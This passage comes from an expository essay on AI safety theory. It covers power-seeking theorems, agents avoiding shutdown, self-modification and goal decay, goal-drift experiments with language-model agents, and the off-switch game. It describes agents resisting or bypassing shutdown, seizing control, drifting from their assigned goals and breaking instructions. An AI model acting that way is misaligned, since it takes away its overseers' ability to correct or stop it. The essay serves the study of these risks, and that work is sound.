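| 3 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

An optimal agent survives in four of the six assignments, and we can see why by swapping utilities. In assignment 1, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple gives assignment 3, and swapping those of the ghost and the cherry gives assignment 6. The same swaps turn assignment 2 into assignments 4 and 5. Each assignment that favours death therefore yields two that favour survival, and all four are different.

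### The counting theorem

The general argument needs only a decision rule whose choices change when its goal changes in this way. Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule retargetable. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let p(A | u) be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in A when its goal is u. The rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n reassignments that meet three conditions:

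1. Whenever the rule favours A, so that p(A | u) > p(B | u), each of the n reassignments makes it favour B.
2. Each reassignment produces a goal that is among those under consideration.
3. No two of the reassignments ever produce the same goal.

The theorem states that in every orbit, the rule then favours B for at least n times as many goals as it favours A. To see why, suppose the rule favours A for k goals in an orbit. Each of the n reassignments turns those k goals into k goals for which the rule favours B. The third condition rules out overlap between these n sets, so the rule favours B for at least nk goals. In the Pac-Man example, k and n are both 2, which gives the four assignments that favour survival.

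If survival led to 500 possible endings instead of two, the goals favouring survival would outnumber the others by at least 500 to 1. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes both sets of proofs and concludes that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake.

### Which decision rules qualify?

The theorem doesn't require the rule to choose well. Turner and Tadepalli show that it covers optimal choice, Boltzmann choice, satisficing, and quantilizing (choosing at random from the best fraction of the options). It also covers drawing a few options at random and taking the best of them, choosing entirely at random, and anti-rational choice, which always takes the worst option. More generally, it covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, if B contains n copies of A, meaning that swapping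 outcomes turns A into n different parts of B.

A rule that always picks the ghost does not qualify, because no reassignment changes its choice. A rule that always picks the cherry would keep the agent alive whatever its goal, but only because the cherry happens to be an outcome the agent survives.

A short calculation, original here and not taken from Turner and Tadepalli, shows how little the quality of choice matters to the average. Suppose a rule looks only at utilities, and picks the outcome worth 10 with probability a, the one worth 5 with probability b and the one worth 0 with probability c. These probabilities add up to 1. The ghost is worth 10 in two of the six assignments, 5 in two and 0 in two, so the average probability of death is

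(2a + 2b + 2c) / 6 = 1/3.

Any such rule therefore survives with probability 2/3 on average, regardless of how good its choices are. The table gives the survival probability for several rules.

| Rule | Ghost worth 10 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 5 | 33.5% | 75.5% | 91.0% | 2/3 |
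| Satisficer that accepts 3 or more | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2/3 |
| Quantilizer using the best two-thirds | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2/3 |
| Random | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 2/3 |
| Anti-rational | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2/3 |
| Always picks the ghost | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes in which the agent survives. Turner and Tadepalli count the assignments under which an agent is more likely to survive than to die, regardless of how much more likely. By this count, the random agent scores even higher than the optimal one, with all six assignments compared with four.

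### What better decisions change

Better decisions make an agent's behaviour follow its goal more closely. The optimal agent in the table survives either always or never, depending on its goal regarding the ghost, while the random agent has the same chance of surviving under every goal. This matters because designers have some influence over goals.

Suppose the ghost stands for being shut down, and the designers make shutdown the agent's best outcome 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, shutdown is equally likely to be the middle outcome or the worst. The optimal agent avoids shutdown 10% of the time, but a Boltzmann agent at temperature 5 avoids it about 38% of the time. If the designers succeed only 10% of the time, the optimal agent avoids shutdown 90% of the time and the Boltzmann agent about 78%. In this example, noise makes agents harder to shut down when their goals are well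 chosen and somewhat easier to shut down when their goals are badly chosen.

Competence also affects whether an agent can bring about the outcome it picks. The Pac-Man example assumes that it can. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. If an agent failed in half its attempts to escape the ghost, its average chance of survival would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. If an agent instead valued moves for their own sake, regardless of where they led, and only one of five possible moves kept it alive, it would tend to choose one of the other four and die.

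Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. Far more final screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, so most goals defined over final screens favour leaving. But DQN, a learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the room, whatever reward it receives for each item. An algorithm that explores further can find a sword in another room, so raising the sword's reward above the key's can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable for this reason. They wrote in 2022 that trained agents were not dangerous because they could not learn such complex sequences of actions, a protection that weakens as agents improve.

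An agent that knows only some of its options may also seek power in the wrong place. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with a left room and a right room, where the agent has an astronomical number of possible actions. In the left room, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third outcome, another to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. The right room offers more outcomes, but an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two rare actions. It would know of two outcomes in the left room and only one in the right, so it would gain more usable power by going left.

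Learning more increases this agent's power even if nothing else changes. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent acting blindly gets 0.5 on average, one that knows how to reach three of the outcomes gets 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five gets about 0.83. Information is therefore valuable to a bounded agent in a way it isn't to one that already knows everything.

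An imperfect agent may be able to gain a great deal of power even if it can't solve hard problems optimally. Turner considers the objection that computational complexity, the amount of computation a problem requires, limits what any AI could achieve. Turner replies that, by the same logic, Hitler could not have conquered the world because planning the supply lines would have required solving intractable optimisation problems. Approximate solutions are often good enough, though Turner's reply doesn't show that they would be for every plan an AI might try.

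### Would a trained agent have one of these goals?

The theorem counts all the goals in an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

A central objection in Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so the goals it might have had are weak evidence about its behaviour. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Reversing those values would make robbery preferable, but Thorstad could not easily have ended up with the reversed values. Adding blackmail and murder gives four outcomes and 24 possible assignments of value. A crime is the best outcome in 18 of them, but that doesn't mean a decent upbringing has a three-quarters chance of producing a criminal.

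The objection seems right where training determines what an agent values, but training may not determine this for situations the agent has never met. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the counting argument to those situations. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Reaching the coin and reaching the end both fitted the rewards. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

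Krakovna and Kramar assume that training leaves the agent with a goal drawn at random from all those consistent with its training, so the rewards for states it never visited can vary. They suppose the agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It would receive the reward for shutdown only once, but could receive the rewards for some other states repeatedly. If the agent would visit n of those states more than once in expectation, after discounting for delay, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals make it avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine such states.

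The number of states that count depends on the agent's discount factor, a number below 1 by which it multiplies the value of each later time step. With a factor of 0.9, a state the agent first reaches at step 20 and never leaves is worth about 1.35 visits, so it counts. If the agent reaches it only at step 30, it is worth 0.47 visits and doesn't count. With a factor of 0.99, the same state reached at step 30 is worth about 75 visits. More patient agents therefore avoid shutdown under a larger share of goals.

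This answers part of Thorstad's objection, but under strong assumptions. The new situation must not lead to any state the agent visited in training, and the agent must act optimally on its new goal. Also, the goals that fit the training data may not be equally likely, because a learning process can favour some of them.

The agent may not have a goal of this kind. Turner and Tadepalli caution that training a neural network with a reward doesn't ensure that it will pursue that reward, because the reward acts by changing the network during training. They therefore treat the whole training process as the decision rule, with a reward function as input and behaviour as output. The theorem could then apply even to a network that only followed reflexes, provided that training it on different rewards would have produced suitably different behaviour. Such a network resembles Omohundro's rationally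 shaped systems, except that the process shaping it doesn't have to be rational.

Thorstad's Dreamland example challenges the use of such counts to predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. Dreamland now contains more outcomes than the world outside it, so by the same count most goals favour going in. If agents would go in, the danger is easy to remove. If the agents would instead see that the dream states are all much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

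This is a version of the duplicates problem from Boltzmann choice. One reply is that the outcomes of staying switched on differ in ways that agents care about, while the dream states differ only in name. For example, a chess robot cares how many games it wins, but not which dream state it is in. I find this plausible, but it requires knowing something about what agents value, and the counting argument was supposed to work without that knowledge.

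### How much power, and at whose expense?

Even if an agent's goals make power useful, it may not pursue power, or may pursue only a little. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if it were possible to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

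An agent can also avoid shutdown without trying to take over the world. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent might use that ability to do good. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with long time horizons would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model suggests how an agent could cause harm without any wish to dominate. Their agent strips a region because it wants the resources and cares too little about what happens there. In Thorstad's bank example, by contrast, someone who cares enough about the victims leaves the money alone. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns how much weight AI systems will give to people's interests.

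Thorstad is optimistic about this because language models understand morality well. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal suggests that the model recognised this would be wrong, but it is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do during a long task, because models that can explain a task's purpose sometimes still exploit loopholes in its wording.

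Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the power-seeking claim. The agents maximise expected utility, but nobody knows their goals, and no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they prefer. One option gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If an option offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

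The prediction can fail when a choice involves trade-offs, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two options. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict choices in such cases without more information about the agents' goals.

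The prediction is most useful when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want to take that chance, unless it already expected to do well or the attempt required large sacrifices. The prediction is much less useful in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and none can get close to total control. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom has complete power over the toppings, but only because the others would defer.

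Tarsney's results assume perfect rationality, and a noisy agent would sometimes turn down power that a perfectly rational one would always take. This protects people less if the agent gets many chances to take power and can't easily lose it afterward. An agent with a 10% chance of seizing control at each opportunity has about an 88% chance of doing so within 20 independent opportunities.

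## Do safety guarantees for perfectly rational agents survive approximation?

Approximation weakens two reassuring theorems about perfectly rational agents. The first is that an agent that can rewrite its own program has no reason to corrupt its goals, provided it plans perfectly. If it makes tiny errors in its choices, it can end up achieving nothing. The second is that a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them switch it off. A robot that is too sure of a faulty model of human wishes will ignore its off switch.

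### Why a perfect agent keeps its goals

Omohundro argued that a rational agent protects its goals because a future self that shares them is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the program that will select its next action. The agent can switch to any program at any step, and its utility function assigns no value to the switch itself.

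In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It types the command because its future self will then rate everything as perfect. Afterwards it has no interest in chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its own actions as though rewriting couldn't change them. It sees no difference between typing the command and leaving it alone, so it may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it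 correctly predicts that the new program would stop trying to win, so it doesn't type the command.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal program, every program it later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but no rewrite lowers its expected utility.

Even for perfect agents, this protection has drawbacks. It covers the utility function but not the information that goes into it, so the agent might still tamper with the chess program's reports of who won. If the designers got the utility function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. And if they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself so that it stops learning.

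### Four ways to fall short

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes the assumption of perfect rationality in four ways. An epsilon-optimizer's choices can fall short of the best available expected value by up to a small amount, ε. A misaligned agent's utility function can be wrong by up to ε at each step. An ignorant agent can be off by up to ε in the probability it gives to any event at the next step. An impatient agent discounts the future too heavily. Only the epsilon-optimizer makes errors in choosing, while the others choose perfectly given their mistaken utilities, beliefs or discount rates.

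Each step is worth between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor (γ in the table) of 0.9, an agent can achieve at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from any point onwards. Tětek and colleagues define the loss at step t as the most value the agent could achieve from then on, minus the value it will achieve. They do not discount either value for the steps before t.

| Imperfection | Worst-case loss at step t | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
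|---|---|---|
| Errors in choosing | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 1 at step 45, 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at any step |

A wrong utility function does limited damage. If one action is worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99, it may choose the worse one every time and lose 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 over 10 steps.

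Wrong beliefs can make an agent lose more value because they can lead to permanent damage. Suppose a machine produces 1 unit of value per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. Careful handling never breaks it and careless handling breaks it 2% of the time, but the agent thinks the risk is 1% either way, so it may be careless at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would then lose about 1.5 of the possible 10 units. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same error would lose about 66 of the possible 100.

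Discounting the future too heavily can do even more harm. If a good step is worth 1 and an empty step 0, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers seven good steps followed by nothing, which it values at 5.2, to seven empty steps followed by good ones forever, which it values at 4.8. If the correct discount factor is 0.99, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2. The loss can therefore be very large even if it never grows.

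### How a small error grows

An agent that chooses perfectly preserves its errors of knowledge exactly, so they don't grow. By a theorem of Everitt and colleagues, every program the agent adopts is optimal by the same mistaken standard, so later programs do no worse than the original would have done.

An epsilon-optimizer has no such protection, because discounting makes a large loss in the distant future count for little at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 that begins at step 67 counts at step 1 as 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or just under 0.01. The agent can therefore adopt a series of programs, each handing over to the next, that act perfectly for 66 steps and then get everything wrong, and its choice at step 1 is still within ε of the best. Tětek and colleagues use a similar chain to show that their bound is close to the true worst case.

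The decline can also be gradual. Each program discounts its successor's losses by 10%, so it can accept a successor whose losses are a ninth larger than its own. A loss of 0.01 grows to about 1 after 44 handovers and reaches the maximum after 66.

Making the agent more accurate delays this only briefly. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.001 postpones the total loss from step 67 to step 89. Making the agent more patient delays it longer. With ε at 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss doesn't become total until step 918.

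These figures are averages over everything that might happen, and an unlucky agent can fail much sooner. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a certain signal appears at step 1. A program that does everything wrong after the signal loses 9 if the signal appears, but only 0.009 on average, so an epsilon-optimizer might adopt it immediately.

### How realistic is the decay?

Tětek and colleagues state the assumptions behind these bounds, several of which make the result pessimistic. They analyze the worst case, so designers learn what they can't rule out but not what usually happens. Their agent can rewrite itself without limit, and nobody can correct it. They also strictly cap the size of the error, whereas real errors would vary. They expect similar growth in other realistic models of bounded rationality, but haven't proved it.

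The result also depends on whose discounting is used to measure the loss. If people cared as little about step 67 as the agent does, they would value the loss from the decay at 0.01 at most. The decay matters when designers use discounting only to make planning manageable and care much more about later steps than the agent does. But then the agent is also too impatient, and could do badly for that reason even if it never rewrote itself.

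The decay can also occur without self-modification. A fixed program that worked for 66 steps and then stopped would pass the same test at step 1. For agents that can't rewrite themselves, the bound stays constant only if every later choice is also within ε of the best. This is a natural assumption when the same procedure makes every choice. Rewriting is dangerous because it can replace that procedure with a worse one.

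Other theorems suggest that self-modification is safe only within limits. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that agents that revise how they learn keep their general guarantees of learning from limited data only if there is a fixed ceiling on the complexity of the models they could ever switch to. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how an agent can get worse without any change in its goals. The agent improves as measured by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what its designers want, while its true score falls.

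An agent that can check its own results may recover from bad rewrites. *Gödel Agent* (2024) tested a language-model agent that rewrites its own code on school mathematics problems. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 trials, but only 14 trials ended with the agent worse than it began, because the agent could change direction or return to an earlier version. Such checks are easy when each rewrite gets a test score immediately, but they would be much harder for a goal whose results appear only after many steps, which is the case where the theorem predicts trouble.

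### Goal drift in language models

Researchers have measured a related problem called goal drift, in which a language-model agent gradually departs from the goal its developers set. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, set a goal such as maximising profit. The models then faced pressure from emails and news articles to pursue a competing goal, such as reducing carbon emissions. A drift score of 0 meant the agent followed its goal as closely as it did without pressure, and the maximum score was 1.

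When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more emphatic prompt reduced them significantly. Drift was harder to prevent when an agent had to switch goals, for example by pursuing profit for a while and then low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it didn't sell quite all of its old shares. Failing to sell old shares was generally a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

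The cause seems to be imitation, which is very different from the discounting in the theorem. When Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier trading record with filler of the same length, the agents drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the record but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased as the examples accumulated. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

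Newer models resist the original pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found essentially no drift over 30 steps in the 2025 models they tested. But when these models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, some of them, including Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, continued its mistake. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the tests. In a long version of the test in which the goal changed, most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the shares they had inherited.

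A score for goal drift doesn't show whether the drift is harmful. Menon and colleagues also instructed agents in a simulated emergency room to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Despite pressure from messages and patients' deaths to treat the sickest first, most of the models kept putting insured patients first, which counted as success.

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that coding agents often drift towards values they already hold. In one test, the researchers told agents to skip a security check to make the software faster, but added code comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction increasingly often over 12 tasks, and in every run by the ninth. When the researchers told it to favour security and added comments in favour of speed, it followed the instruction. Agents didn't always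 drift towards protective values. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy in response to comments that personal data would make the results more useful. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), researchers have no standard measure of drift, and distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem.

None of these trading, hospital or coding agents rewrote its own program, so the experiments are weak evidence about the theorem. But they show that good behaviour at the start doesn't guarantee good behaviour later, even when the program stays the same.

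Agents that update themselves are closer to the agents the theorem describes. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied models that train on tasks they generate themselves, and agents that store lessons from earlier work. Safety declined in every model that trained on its own tasks, and it fell progressively in two models tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder refused 99.4% of harmful requests at first, but only 54.4% after collecting strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks.

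This decline was cumulative, as in the theorem, but probably had a different cause. The agents learned from whatever succeeded rather than choosing their updates by calculating expected utility, and success at a programming task doesn't require caution about harmful requests. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar result, in which initially aligned agents became less aligned as high rewards reinforced their deviations.

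Human correction, which the theorem leaves out, could limit both kinds of decline, but it isn't always simple. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the experimenter replaced an agent's self-description, which emphasised careful reasoning, with one that favoured decisive answers. After the agent had built up memories under the new description, restoring the original one did not restore its original behaviour. *MicroVerse* (2026) cautions that a rewritten identity profile can also mislead, because an agent that rewrites its own profile hasn't necessarily changed its values or actions. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes training a second agent to detect and correct drift as it happens, which is difficult because each step may look plausible by itself.

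### The off-switch game

Correction works only if the agent accepts it. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction, and the realistic agent in the self-modification theorem would resist it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed solving this by making the robot uncertain about its goal. The robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values.

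In the game, the robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the human always decided correctly, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5, so the robot still waits. The table shows how its decision depends on its confidence.

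| Chance the robot gives to +10 | Act at once | Wait for the human | Switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | −9.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0 |

If a human decides correctly 95% of the time, a robot that is 99% confident an action is good will take it without consulting the human, because the human is more likely to block a good action by mistake than to catch a bad one. In this example, the robot bypasses the human whenever its confidence is above 95%.

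A robot can be right to bypass the human if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. The danger comes from unjustified confidence. If the true chance is 60% but the robot believes it is 99%, the robot acts at once, and the human gets 2 on average instead of 5.5. The robot still maximises expected utility given its beliefs. Its rationality is bounded in how it formed those beliefs, so better planning would not make it wait.

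Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for the human to decide is never worse than the robot's alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They model a fallible human with Boltzmann choice. At a temperature of 3.4, the human chooses wrongly 5% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but 43% of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. A robot that is 60% confident that the action is good in each case would leave the large decision to the human and make the small one itself.

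They also derive a general formula for cases where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C),

where π′ is how quickly the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A wide spread of possible values favours waiting, as long as the human's decisions track the value. If they don't, the human's decision is no more informative than a lightning strike, and waiting only risks losing a good action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

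Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. If a robot had good reason to be 99% confident but acted as though it were 60% sure, its payoff would be 9.4 instead of 9.8. This loss is small, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. Their result also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

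### An error the robot doesn't suspect

Uncertainty helps only if it allows for the mistake the designers made. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a robot that learns a human's goals from the human's instructions. The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a 10% chance that a programming error has turned the minus sign into a plus, in which case the robot thinks the risky option is worth 2 or 54, both more than the safe option.

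A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human orders, because that option looks better to it than the safe one for both values of θ. The orders give the robot information about θ, but its mistake is about the sign. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the result is −50. This lowers the average by 2.5, more than the 2 points the robot could earn at best. An off switch doesn't help. The robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the order to stop.

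Carey explains that the earlier theorems don't apply here because they assume the robot draws correct conclusions about the human's values from the evidence. A bounded agent is unlikely to meet this condition, because every approximation in its reasoning would have to be free of relevant errors. If an approximation rules out the truth from the start, more evidence won't help the robot find it. A robot could follow human orders for a trial period and then check whether its model would have predicted them, but Carey points out that if a system handles only some kinds of error, humans still can't correct the others.

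Designers could instead hard-code the robot to shut down whenever a human tells it to. In Carey's game, the human can then order the safe option first. A working robot obeys, for a payoff of 1. A faulty robot reveals its fault by disobeying, and the human switches it off, for a payoff of 0. The average payoff is 0.9. Carey therefore prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified component to one that depends on a flawless model of human values.

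Even a hard-coded off switch fails if the robot can avoid situations where a human could use it, because a faulty robot will avoid them if it expects to gain by carrying on. A large reward for shutting down would make working robots shut down too. Another approach gives the robot preferences designed to keep it from opposing shutdown, but a simple version fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, repeats Carey's warning that uncertainty makes a system accept correction only if the designers specify that uncertainty properly.

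*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to a human and a robot who see only part of the situation, and examines what they can learn from each other. A limited view can make even a careful human unreliable. In the example with stakes of 10, if the human erred 30% of the time, the robot would bypass the switch whenever it was more than 70% confident that its action was good.

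*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a person who acts almost perfectly may still fail to correct a robot that infers the person's goal from their actions. Suppose a robot is 90% sure that someone wants coffee, but the person wants tea and reaches for the kettle. A tea drinker would always start with the kettle, whereas a coffee drinker would be equally likely to start with the kettle or the grinder. The robot's belief in tea rises from 10% to only 18%, so it goes on preparing coffee. The person could do better by taking out the tea bags first, even if that were slightly slower, provided the robot understood that people sometimes choose an action to show what they want.

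## Does limited reasoning make agents more or less cooperative with each other?

Limited reasoning can make agents cooperate where perfectly rational agents would betray each other, because timing a betrayal well takes memory and attention to small gains. It can also cause conflict if agents make threats before working out how others will respond. In early experiments, language models that reasoned at length cooperated less, but later experiments suggest that training matters more than how long a model reasons.

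### Why perfect reasoners betray each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each instead of 3.

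When the game is repeated, players can punish a defection in later rounds. But if both know there will be exactly 100 rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both defect then. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. This reasoning, called backward induction, continues to the first round. Two perfectly rational players who are certain of each other's rationality therefore defect in every round and end up with 100 points each, when they could have had 300 each by cooperating.

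In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The game theorist Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma leads to defection in every round, yet people who play it in experiments often manage some cooperation.

### Players who cannot count the rounds

Neyman had offered an explanation in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). The players still maximise their points, but each must choose an automaton with a limited number of internal states to play for them, much as Omohundro's shaper does. The automaton's only input is its partner's moves.

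The strategy "cooperate until betrayed, then always defect" needs only two states. The table shows what a player gains by defecting first against a partner who follows this strategy.

| First defection | Points from then on | Points from continued cooperation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Round 99 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Round 90 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 33 | −19 |
| Round 1 | 4 + 99 = 103 | 300 | −197 |

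Against an opponent that cooperates until betrayed, an automaton gains only by defecting in the last round. To do that, it has to count 99 rounds of identical cooperation, which takes 100 states. An automaton with 99 states must defect by round 99 or not at all, so it does best to cooperate throughout. If both players have between 2 and 99 states, "cooperate until betrayed" is therefore an equilibrium, and both get 300 points.

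Neyman's theorem also covers players with enough states to count the rounds. In a game of T rounds, for any positive whole number k, the players may have anywhere from T^(1/k) to Tᵏ states. If the game is long enough, it has an equilibrium whose average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. With k = 10, that means at least 2.9 points a round instead of 3. The usual way to build such an equilibrium is to have the players open with an irregular sequence of moves that each must remember, which uses up the states they would need for counting.

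Cooperation of this kind disappears only when memory is enormous. In a 100-round game, an automaton with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 states, or about 10³⁰, could respond differently to every possible history of its partner's moves. The memory limit would then have no effect, and the players would again defect in every round. A more general theorem in Neyman's survey limits memory only for the player with less of it, so a limited agent may be able to cooperate even with a far more capable one.

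These theorems show that limited players can cooperate, but they don't guarantee cooperation. An automaton that always defects needs only one state, and two such automata playing each other are still in equilibrium.

### Players who ignore small gains

In 1980, the economist Roy Radner proposed another way for players to sustain cooperation. Radner's players can count the rounds, but they don't change strategy for a very small gain. In the 100-round game, the best deviation from "cooperate until betrayed" gains 1 point, or 0.01 a round. Players who ignore gains that small cooperate to the end. The tolerance they need shrinks as the game gets longer, to 0.001 a round for 1,000 rounds. Such players are epsilon-optimizers, and their tolerance makes both of them better off here, though the same tolerance could ruin an agent able to rewrite itself.

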